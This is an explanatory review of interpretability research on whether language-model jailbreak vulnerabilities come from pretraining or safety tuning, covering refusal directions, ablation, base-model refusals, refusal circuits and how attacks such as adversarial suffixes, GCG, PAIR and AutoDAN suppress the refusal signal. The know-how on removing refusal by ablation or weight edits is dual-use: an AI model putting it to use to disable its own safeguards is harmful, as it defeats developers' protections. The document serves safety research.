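# Where jailbreak vulnerabilities come from: pretraining or safety tuning

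## What the question asks and what would answer it

A jailbreak, or adversarial prompt, is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. People write these prompts by hand, for instance as role-play, or find them with an automatic search over text strings. A chat model goes through at least two kinds of training before release. The weakness these prompts exploit could come from either kind, or from the way the later training builds on the earlier. Knowing which would help a developer decide whether to change the text a model first learns from or the examples that teach it to refuse.

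In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired responses, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used form. Safety tuning means the parts of SFT and preference training that teach refusal. A model that has gone through all these stages is an aligned model, also called a chat or instruct model.

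Real training pipelines have more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to longer contexts, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. The order also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after their later training, describes one model, Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO. The OLMo and Apertus families are especially useful for studying where vulnerabilities come from, because their developers publish the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each stage. For most models, outsiders get only the finished model and perhaps the base model.

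The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge, normally another language model, finds that the target complied. The judge's errors can change the result substantially. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured a closely related rate, how often 150 small models failed to refuse a large set of jailbreak prompts. Their judge put the average at 0.528, but they corrected it to 0.278 after auditing the judge's labels.

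### The refusal direction

Attack success rates measure a model's behaviour, but much of the evidence on where vulnerabilities come from is based on its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in these vectors, often as a direction in the vector space.

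One way to look for a feature is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations for two groups of prompts and fits a linear classifier, a weighted sum with a threshold, to separate them. The results are easy to overinterpret. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, fitted probes to 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive in China, and got perfect accuracy. He got the same result for food against technology, and even for randomly shuffled labels, because 48 points in 4,096 dimensions can be separated under almost any labeling. On prompts held back from the fitting, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled labels, but was 73 to 100% for the true ones, depending on the model. Probe accuracy is therefore informative mainly on held-back prompts, and even there it shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses that information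 requires intervening on the activations.

The refusal direction is the best-known object of such interventions, and the calculation behind it is very simple. Run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each set and subtract:

$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

So far r only describes two groups of prompts. It earns its name if changing it changes refusal, and the standard check is ablation. Scale r to length one, call the result $\hat{r}$, and take away from every activation x its projection on that direction:

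$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Whatever lies at right angles to r stays as it was.

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (3, 6) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 5), and two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request arrives at x = (5, 5). Its component along $\hat{r}$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so its projection is (4.2, 5.6), and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6). Now take a harmless request at (2, 1). Its component is 2, its projection is (1.2, 1.6), and ablation again leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two requests differed only along r, so without that direction the later layers have no way to treat them differently. Steering goes the other way: add r to the harmless request at (2, 1) and it lands on (5, 5), exactly where the harmful one was. (In a real model two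 requests also differ along thousands of other directions, and ablation leaves those differences alone.)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction whose removal nearly eliminated refusal on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. They scored the responses for both refusals and unsafe content, since a model could stop refusing and still produce nothing harmful. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. They could also remove the direction permanently with a small, rank-one edit to the weights.

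This result shows how little it takes to remove refusal, but it leaves the question of origins open. All 13 models were aligned, so the experiment doesn't show what their base versions contained. Later researchers, whose work Chang and colleagues review, have also questioned the word "single", describing refusal as a cone of several dimensions or as a signal separate from harm.

### Three steps in a refusal

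The harmful requests used to compute r are also, in an aligned model, the ones the model refuses. So r could represent harmfulness, refusal, or a blend of the two, and we can't tell which from the subtraction.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared the model's activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests sat close to refused harmful ones, so the activations there grouped requests by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, after the template markers that close the user's turn, accepted harmful requests sat close to accepted harmless ones, so the activations there grouped requests by whether the model was about to refuse. Removing those markers made the models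 refuse far fewer harmful requests. The harmfulness and refusal directions found at these two places are nearly unrelated. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues.

They also needed a causal test, because steering along either direction can produce refusals. So they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, it replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes this to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". A reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question isn't really a refusal. They conceded much of this, replying that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for something that pushes the model towards words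 of refusal, and that whether models represent declining as a concept is a further question. Their bomb example supports this reading, because there the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which makes sense as a push towards negative words but not as a judgement of harm.

A model's internal decision to refuse does not by itself produce a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a 2026 study of a multilingual model, reports that adding a harm direction once, at layer 10, raised the probability of a refusal token at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and had vanished by layer 18. Adding the direction again for every token the model wrote brought refusals back, with a recovery score of 0.65. In that model at least, refusal develops as the response is written.

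It therefore helps to split a refusal into three steps: recognising harm, turning that recognition into a refusal, and writing the answer. "Recognising" here means only that the model's activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests. Frank makes almost the same division in his work on political censorship, calling the steps detection, routing and output. He infers routing when an intervention changes the response but leaves detection intact. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares refusal across training methods, builds on earlier findings that recognition and execution happen in different layers.

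We can ask which training stage supplied each step. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) does roughly this for OLMo 3 in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. At step 1,000 of pretraining, the directions that separate moral from neutral text already had a cosine of 0.869 with their fully trained form, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. The aligned model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. That is about twice what a matched random comparison gives, so a faint precursor exists. This evidence suggests that pretraining supplied most of the first step and safety tuning most of the second, but it comes from one model, and sensitivity to moral content is broader than recognition of a harmful request.

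### Three hypotheses and an older debate

Under the inheritance hypothesis, an adversarial prompt works on an aligned model by exploiting a tendency learned in pretraining, such as continuing certain kinds of text or staying in character. On this view, safety tuning adds refusals without removing that tendency, so a different safety tuning of the same base model would leave the same vulnerability.

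The tuning hypothesis is that jailbreak vulnerabilities come from safety tuning. If that training teaches a model to refuse through a single narrow signal, or by opening with a stock phrase, it adds a weakness that the base model didn't have. A jailbreak prompt then works by suppressing the signal or the phrase.

According to the link hypothesis, a model may be able to both recognize harm and refuse, and the vulnerability comes from how tuning connected the two. For example, a model might represent harm across many languages and formats but have learned to act on that representation in only a few. Some successful prompts lower the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high, though others lower both. *HARC* (2026) starts from the premise that harmfulness and refusal are separable, and proposes tuning that couples them.

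The link hypothesis is worth separating from the tuning hypothesis, even though safety tuning builds the link, because the two differ on the base model's role. If the problem is a thin refusal signal, it is thin whatever the base model is like. But the quality of a link depends on both the tuning and the base model, so the same tuning data could produce a good link in one base model and a bad one in another.

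Researchers on image classifiers had a similar argument some years earlier. An adversarial example there is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that make the classifier name the wrong object. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these examples, which many had regarded as glitches, exploit real predictive features, patterns that correlate with the correct label across the data but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They altered each training picture so that a classifier mistook it for another class, chosen at random, and then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it still scored 63.3% on ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. When they instead used the same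 wrong class for every picture in a given class, which made the visible content actively misleading, the score was still 43.7%. The account also explains transfer, in which an attack found on one model works on another, because models trained on similar data learn similar features.

Ilyas and colleagues noted that other causes could exist alongside this one, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, have since separated two kinds of adversarial example. They trained further copies of a classifier from different random seeds and checked whether each altered picture also changed the copies' outputs. Some pictures fooled only the original, and they call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. When they deliberately made examples that would not transfer to other models, cropping and flipping restored the correct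 answer in about 86% of cases. Jailbreaks might divide in a similar way, with some prompts using something any model would learn from human text and others using a quirk of a single training run. But these classifiers learned their task in one stage, so the debate doesn't help us choose between the tuning and link hypotheses.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Four kinds of test bear on the choice. The predictions below are for pure versions of each hypothesis.

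| Test | Inherited from pretraining | Created by safety tuning | In the link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect base checkpoints | The features that the prompts act on are already present, and the prompts shift them in the same way | The fragile part is absent | Recognition of harm is present, with little connection to refusing |
| Move prompts between checkpoints | Prompts still work on other tunings of the same base model | Prompts still work on other base models with the same tuning | Prompts carry over best where base model and tuning both match |
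| Change the pretraining data, keep the tuning | Attack success changes | Attack success hardly changes | Attack success changes if the new data alter how the model represents harm, or already tie harm to declining |
| Change the tuning, keep the base model | Largely the same prompts work | Different prompts work | Tuning that ties refusal to recognition over more kinds of input reduces attack success |

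Actual experiments seldom fit neatly into one cell. Chang and colleagues come close to a clean design for moving prompts between models. They pretrained three base models on each of 25 data recipes, then gave every base model the same safety tuning twice, with the examples in a different order. They then compared which prompts broke which models. The results correlated at 0.984 between two tunings of the same base model, 0.811 between two pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data.

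A pure tuning hypothesis does not easily explain the drop in agreement from 0.984 to 0.811, because the safety examples were the same throughout. The 0.811 is still high, which gives the hypothesis some support, but part of that agreement is trivial because every model tends to refuse the plainest requests and give way to the strongest attack templates. The inheritance hypothesis fits better, but it needs to account for the fact that most of what a base model contributed here came from the particular pretraining run and little came from its data. Even when one run was repeated from the same random seed, the resulting models agreed with the originals only slightly more than models from two separate runs agree with each other. The link hypothesis also fits, since tuning has to attach to whatever internal arrangement a run produced. The models had at most a billion parameters, and nobody has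 repeated the comparison at the size of a commercial system.

In the same experiment, the pretraining data recipe had little influence on which prompts worked, but it accounted for about 49% of the differences between models in how often prompts worked (with a wide interval, from 12 to 70%). A test that changes the pretraining data could therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same models, depending on whether a study reports only the overall success rate or only the overlap in which prompts worked.

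It is hard to change one thing at a time in tuning, even though changing the tuning seems the easiest of the four because it takes much less compute than pretraining. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows the refusal direction through a series of released OLMo checkpoints, but cautions that these differ in objective, data and optimisation history all at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one stage. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* instead uses the same 256 pairs of prompts to extract refusal directions from models with different training objectives, and compares their angles. This shows whether tuning changed the geometry, but a separate measurement is needed to show whether it changed which prompts succeed.

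### Two traps

A base model may sometimes decline a harmful request, but it hasn't been trained to refuse, so its attack success rate means something different from an aligned model's. Suppose an aligned model complies with 2 of 100 harmful requests when they are put plainly and with 62 when an adversarial prompt is added, while its base model complies with 60 put plainly and 62 with the prompt. Both have an attack success rate of 62%, but the prompt added 60 successes for the aligned model and only 2 for the base model. It would be a mistake to call the base model "just as vulnerable", because it had no trained refusal for the prompt to overcome.

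Low compliance rates in base models can also mislead. Given a harmful request, a base model may continue with similar questions or an imitation forum thread, and a judge will record no compliance even though safety behaviour played no part. Base models also lack the chat training that gives the template markers their role, and Zhao and colleagues found that refusal forms around those markers. Internal measurements need the same care. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, the OLMo base checkpoint showed little refusal on 60 harmful requests, and ablating its estimated refusal direction changed almost nothing. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablation had a clear effect. The calculation returns a vector r for any two sets of prompts, but the base model had almost no refusal for that vector to control. It is more informative to measure how much a jailbreak prompt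 changes a base model's behaviour relative to the plain request, or to test whether the prompt moves the activations as it does in the aligned version.

The word "pretrained" can also mislead, because many authors use it for any model that someone else has trained and released, including models with full safety tuning. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, report that adversarial prompts found on a "pretrained" model transfer best to models fine-tuned from it. Their source models are releases such as Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8b-Instruct, and they define the source model as already aligned. The weakness could therefore have entered at any point before release, including during safety tuning, so the result is not direct support for the inheritance hypothesis.

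## Refusals in models that have had no safety tuning

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety tuning repurposes a representation that models already have from pretraining. They took the refusal direction from each chat model and ran the corresponding base model on harmful and harmless requests. The base model's activations already aligned with the direction on harmful requests, and did so much less on harmless ones. This result complicates the view, which many researchers used to hold, that a language model learns to refuse only during safety tuning. Arditi and colleagues took that view themselves in an appendix, where they wrote that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". However, the direction may only track whether a request is harmful, and this comparison did not look at what the base models wrote.

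In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

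To test whether base and chat models refuse through the same mechanism, they used 32 pairs of requests to compute one refusal direction in each base model and another in its chat version, then applied both to the base model. Adding either direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and made them refuse harmless requests too. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, ablating either direction removed most of the base model's refusals.

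The ablation result is stronger evidence than the result from adding a vector, because Kissane and colleagues could tune the strength of the vector they added. Suppose the refusal directions of the base and chat models have a cosine of c. Adding k units of the chat direction moves the activations ck units along the base direction, so even a small c has an effect if k is large enough. Ablating the chat direction removes only a fraction c² of a signal that lies along the base direction. In OLMo 3, where Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.155, that fraction would be 2.4%, so ablation should hardly change the base model's refusals. The chat directions in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 presumably overlap far more with whatever their base models use to refuse.

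OLMo 3 does look like a different case. Reblitz-Richardson followed the base model's direction through 13 late pretraining checkpoints. Its cosine with its final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, but its cosine with the aligned model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so further pretraining was not bringing the two directions together. Some of the gap may come from measuring both directions at the template token just before the answer, which has little significance for a base model.

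LLaMA 1 behaved differently from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version, Vicuna 7B, gave long moralising explanations. Adding a refusal direction produced more refusals, as in the other models. But when the direction came from LLaMA 1's own activations, these were often what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model responds that it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. Ablation barely reduced LLaMA 1's refusals. In Vicuna, ablating the direction found in Vicuna reduced refusals, but ablating the one found in LLaMA 1 did not. Tuning seems to have added a new refusal mechanism to LLaMA 1, whereas it seems to have strengthened an existing one in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Kissane and colleagues caution that the difference could instead be because LLaMA 1 is a weaker model,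 which sometimes just repeats the instruction.

### Did chatbots teach them to refuse?

Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were both released after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their pretraining text may contain transcripts of ChatGPT refusing requests. A model that learns to predict such transcripts also learns to refuse.

Their developers also shaped the pretraining text deliberately. The developers of Qwen 2 report that they used earlier Qwen models to filter and synthesise pretraining data, and that they mixed in instruction data, as they had for previous Qwen models. Base Qwen 1.5 handled the chat template well, which would be surprising if it had never seen chat data. Gemma 2's developers filtered their data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Such a filter removes text in which someone asks for something harmful and gets it, which could make a refusal a more likely continuation even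 though the filter adds no refusals.

If the objection is right, these models learned to refuse during pretraining, but what they learned came partly from another model's safety tuning.

LLaMA 1 is the best evidence against the objection that base models learned to refuse from chatbot text in their training data. All of its web text predates November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other sources, such as code and books, make up less than 10% of the mixture and are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. Kissane and colleagues later tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public collection called the Pile, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests. They add that the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data end in September 2022, also refuses.

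A base model can decline harmful requests without having read ChatGPT's refusals. It could plausibly have learned to do so from ordinary human writing, since people often write online that they are sorry but can't help, or don't know how. A base model continuing the words of an "assistant" may also predict that an assistant would turn down a criminal request.

These results do not show that the better-organised refusals of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 would have arisen without leakage. LLaMA 1 is the only model from before ChatGPT that went through the internal tests, and ablation failed on it, so the shared mechanism is missing in the one case that would have answered the objection. Pythia's 13% is even weaker evidence, because Kissane and colleagues gave no matching figure for harmless requests, and a model that often writes nonsense may open some answers with "I can't" whatever the request.

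Contamination does not fully explain which models refuse without safety tuning, either. The OLMo 2 base checkpoint in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* hardly refuses, even though its pretraining data are recent.

Clean comparisons are becoming harder to make with newly collected text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that the share of crawlable web pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains to 27.5% on the least linked. It is unknown how much of this text consists of refusals. A developer who wants a base model free of chatbot influence would probably have to train on text collected before 2022.

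### A sparse circuit for refusing

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for a circuit behind base-model refusals, meaning a small subset of a network's components that carries out that behaviour. It first measured how often three base models refused harmful queries from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama 3 8B refused 48.04% of them, Qwen 2.5 7B 35.15% and Mistral 7B 15.63%. The decimals mean little, since an appendix gives Mistral's rate as 8 of 50 prompts, or 16%. All three models came out after ChatGPT, so these rates don't rule out contamination.

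Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token using many small units called neurons. Yu and colleagues gave every MLP neuron an on-off switch and left all the weights unchanged. They then adjusted the switches by gradient descent on 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and with a harmful answer. Slightly simplified, they minimised

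$$L = -\log p_{\text{circuit}}(\text{refusal}) - \log p_{\text{rest}}(\text{harmful answer}) + 0.05 \times (\text{circuit size})$$

Here $p_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability from the model with only the chosen neurons switched on, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the probability with only the others on. Attention stays on in both cases, so "the circuit alone" includes all of the model's attention. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring neurons after 50 updates, 10,376 of them in Llama. In each model it held under 1% of the parameters. The circuit alone refused 100% of the BeaverTails queries, and the rest of the model refused none.

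They then ablated the circuit and tested the models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals | 55.35% | 0.00% | 37.74% |
| | Attack success | 48.43% | 91.19% | 49.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Refusals | 61.01% | 0.63% | 22.64% |
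| | Attack success | 32.70% | 88.68% | 64.15% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Refusals | 35.85% | 0.63% | 42.14% |
| | Attack success | 42.14% | 88.05% | 35.22% |

Yu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Mistral because the base version didn't reliably follow the prompt format, so only the Llama and Qwen results are evidence about refusals before tuning. Llama's result is cleaner because ablating random neurons barely changed its attack success. In Qwen, random ablation raised attack success by 31 points, more than half of the 56-point rise from ablating the circuit. Each random-ablation figure comes from a single draw of neurons, so it is unclear how typical it is.

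Independent searches of the same checkpoint returned rather different circuits. On average, 26% of the neurons that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both. For circuits of equal size, this means about 41% of the neurons in one are also in the other. The overlap between two random sets this sparse would be about 0.4%, so the circuits overlap far more than chance would produce, but most of any one circuit is replaceable. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may serve basic language ability, in which case even the overlap is weak evidence about refusal.

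They also followed the circuit in Llama through 20 checkpoints of safety tuning, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits from consecutive checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the base model's circuit overlapped by about 0.60 with those found after several steps of tuning. They read this as gradual drift. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret, because two searches of the same checkpoint that start from scratch find circuits with an overlap of only 0.26. Much of the apparent continuity must therefore come from starting each search at the previous circuit.

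### Found or built?

The search may have combined neurons that normally have other functions into a set that produces refusals. If so, the name "refusal circuit" is misleading, because it suggests that these neurons already produced refusals in the base model.

Choosing which parts of a fixed network to switch on is a known way of training it. *Piggyback* (2018) adapts a fixed network to new tasks by learning an on-off mask over its weights for each one. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) applies the same idea to language models. Both methods add a new output layer for each task. A search for refusals doesn't need one, because any language model can already output the words of a refusal.

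In *SafeEvo*, the circuit that Yu and colleagues extracted from Llama refuses 100% of the BeaverTails queries, whereas the full model refuses about 48%. The circuit refuses them all because the search rewarded it for refusing. Circuit searches normally aim to reproduce what the full model does. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) also treats the search as an optimisation problem, but it judges the result by faithfulness to the full model, and it perfectly recovered the circuits of two networks whose workings were known in advance. A circuit that explained Llama's behaviour by that standard would refuse the same queries that Llama refuses. Yu and colleagues also report no test of the isolated circuit on harmless requests. If it refuses those too, its refusals have no connection to recognising harm.

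The ablation is not an independent check either. The second term in the loss trains the rest of the model to give harmful answers, and the "circuit ablated" model is that remainder, so its compliance is partly a result of the search objective.

The experiment shows that a base model contains neurons from which a refuser can easily be put together, and that switching them off can make the model comply. It doesn't show that pretraining had already formed a dedicated refusal circuit, though some evidence points that way. The search was short and changed no weights, its effects carried over to requests from two other datasets, and the ablated models could still write answers coherent enough for a judge to call them unsafe. But carrying over to new requests doesn't distinguish a circuit that was already there from one the search put together, because ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples can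 carry over too.

Better controls could settle this. One would be to run the same search for an arbitrary response that the base model never gives. If that also yielded a tiny circuit with a 100% success rate, the method would evidently be building circuits rather than finding them. *MechRL* (2026), which uses a learned search to look for circuits across many behaviours, checked for this kind of artefact by testing whether each circuit was necessary for its behaviour and specific to it, and whether it contained the components already known to matter.

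### Confining safety tuning to the circuit

Whatever the circuit is, it may be a good place to apply safety training. Yu and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety tuning harms a model's other abilities because it also changes weights unrelated to refusing, so they updated only the neurons in the circuit. They compared this with updating the same number of random neurons, and with low-rank tuning (LoRA), which adds a small correction to the weights throughout the model. The table gives attack success on HarmBench after tuning, and the share of prompts refused on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

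| Model and training | Attack success: whole model | Random neurons | Circuit | Harmless refused: whole model | Random neurons | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 16.98% | 18.87% | 5.66% | 18.8% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, DPO | 16.98% | 6.92% | 0.63% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 0.63% | 20.75% | 6.92% | 28.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, DPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 34.8% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
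| Mistral Instruct, SFT | 0.63% | 9.43% | 2.52% | 7.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Mistral Instruct, DPO | 16.35% | 37.74% | 7.55% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |

Circuit tuning made the models safer than random-neuron tuning did in five of the six cases and tied in the sixth. The advantage held when the comparison was repeated with four training seeds. In Llama, for example, the average attack success rate was 5.48% after circuit tuning and 20.28% after random-neuron tuning. Compared with whole-model tuning, circuit tuning did better in three cases, worse in two and the same in one. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.44 points.

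Refusals of harmless prompts do drop, but the drop seems to have little to do with the circuit. Changing random neurons instead reduces these refusals nearly as much, and in Qwen under DPO it reduces them more. Most of the drop probably comes from changing so few neurons.

Circuit-only SFT taught Llama to refuse blatant requests and very little else, which the HarmBench figures do not show. XSTest includes harmful requests worded to resemble its harmless ones. Llama complied with 64.5% of these before tuning, 62.0% after circuit-only SFT and 50.5% after whole-model SFT. Yu and colleagues report no tests with jailbreak prompts, so the effect of circuit-only tuning on jailbreak vulnerabilities is unknown.

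Tuning the circuit with SFT worked better than tuning random neurons, but this is weak evidence that the circuit is genuine, because the SFT examples came from the same dataset as the prompts used in the search. The search had picked out neurons with a strong influence on this sort of refusal, so training them on more of the same should work well whether or not the circuit is genuine. The DPO results are better evidence because they used different data, and tuning the circuit still clearly beat tuning random neurons in Llama and Mistral. But in Qwen and Mistral the tuned circuits had different sizes from the ablated ones (3,594 neurons against 9,972 in Qwen), so the two experiments seem to concern the same circuit only in Llama.

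### What the prompt and the scoring rule contribute

Base models have no fixed prompt format, and the choice of format can change their refusal rates enormously. Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers as user and assistant. It refused 100% when Kissane and colleagues added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an assistant giving helpful, detailed and polite answers, though many of these were incompetent refusals. They had left this text out for LLaMA 1 to avoid such an effect. Gemma 2 needed an altered template because with the original it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. Comparing base refusal rates across studies is therefore risky. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, 48% against 3%, is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

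Scoring rules also add uncertainty. Kissane and colleagues counted only answers that opened with a refusal phrase, which misses a base model that declines in its own words, such as by calling the request a terrible idea. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) counts any answer that contains one of 22 phrases, including "illegal" and "harmful". That rule would catch more of the unusual refusals, but it would also count answers that comply and add a warning. Even when answers are carefully categorized, the refusal rate depends heavily on how refusal is defined. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests leading aligned models on biology prompts, the same answers give an overall refusal rate of 30.2% under a strict definition and 47.3% under a lenient one that also counts partial compliance and non-responses.

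*SafeEvo* identified refusals on HarmBench from only the first 150 characters of each answer, after some cleaning, and used a separate judge model to label unsafe outputs. For the intact Llama, the refusal and attack success rates add up to 103.8%, so at least 6 of the 159 outputs must have counted as both, perhaps because the model began by declining and then answered.

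## What adversarial prompts do to the refusal signal

Aligned models refuse harmful requests far more reliably than base models, so a successful jailbreak has to disrupt something in the aligned model. It could stop the model from recognising that a request is harmful, or stop that recognition from leading to a refusal. Which of these happens seems to bear directly on where the vulnerability comes from, because in OLMo 3 pretraining apparently supplied most of the recognition and safety tuning most of the refusal. Several groups have recorded chat models' activations during successful jailbreaks to see which of the two changes.

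### A suffix traced through one model

Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix, a string of near-gibberish that made Qwen 1.8B Chat comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding any text. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

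Each layer's attention is split into several heads, which can draw on different earlier tokens. To find the components responsible, Arditi and colleagues projected each component's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. The eight heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix, much of their attention moved to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

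In a language model of this kind, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change anything the model has already computed there, including any recognition of harm. It can only change how information from the request reaches later tokens. This may resolve a conflict that Arditi and colleagues note between their results and earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found that adversarial suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can hold if the harm signal remains at the request but little of it reaches the end of the prompt, where the refusal forms.

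The argument doesn't extend to jailbreaks that put text before the request, such as role-play instructions, because that text can change how the model processes the request itself. The trace also covers only one model and one suffix.

### Do other attacks lower the same signal?

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 7B. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the fourth attack uses handwritten templates. Starting from 400 harmful requests, they kept the successful prompts and measured how far each attack had moved the average activations from those of the plain requests. All four attacks moved the activations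 away from the refusal direction, by much more than expected from a random comparison.

To test whether this shift matters, they ran successful jailbreak prompts through the model and reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average value for plain harmful requests. All four attacks then succeeded far less often, and they concluded that removing this one feature is a general mechanism of jailbreaks.

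The test shows that a jailbreak can't overcome a strong refusal signal, but it doesn't show that lowering the signal was all the jailbreak did. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so putting it back should produce refusals whatever the jailbreak had done.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a given model, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. In four chat models that are easy to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between vectors for different types ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Two control vectors, one for translating the request into Italian (which didn't work as a jailbreak) and one for happiness, were much less similar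 to the jailbreak vectors.

They then subtracted each vector while the model answered prompts that had already succeeded, mostly from other types of jailbreak, so the success rate before subtraction was 100%. They repeated this after removing each vector's component along a "harmfulness" direction, which they computed from harmful requests and harmless rewordings of them.

| Model | Success after subtracting jailbreak vectors | After subtracting them without the harmfulness component | After subtracting a random vector |
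|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

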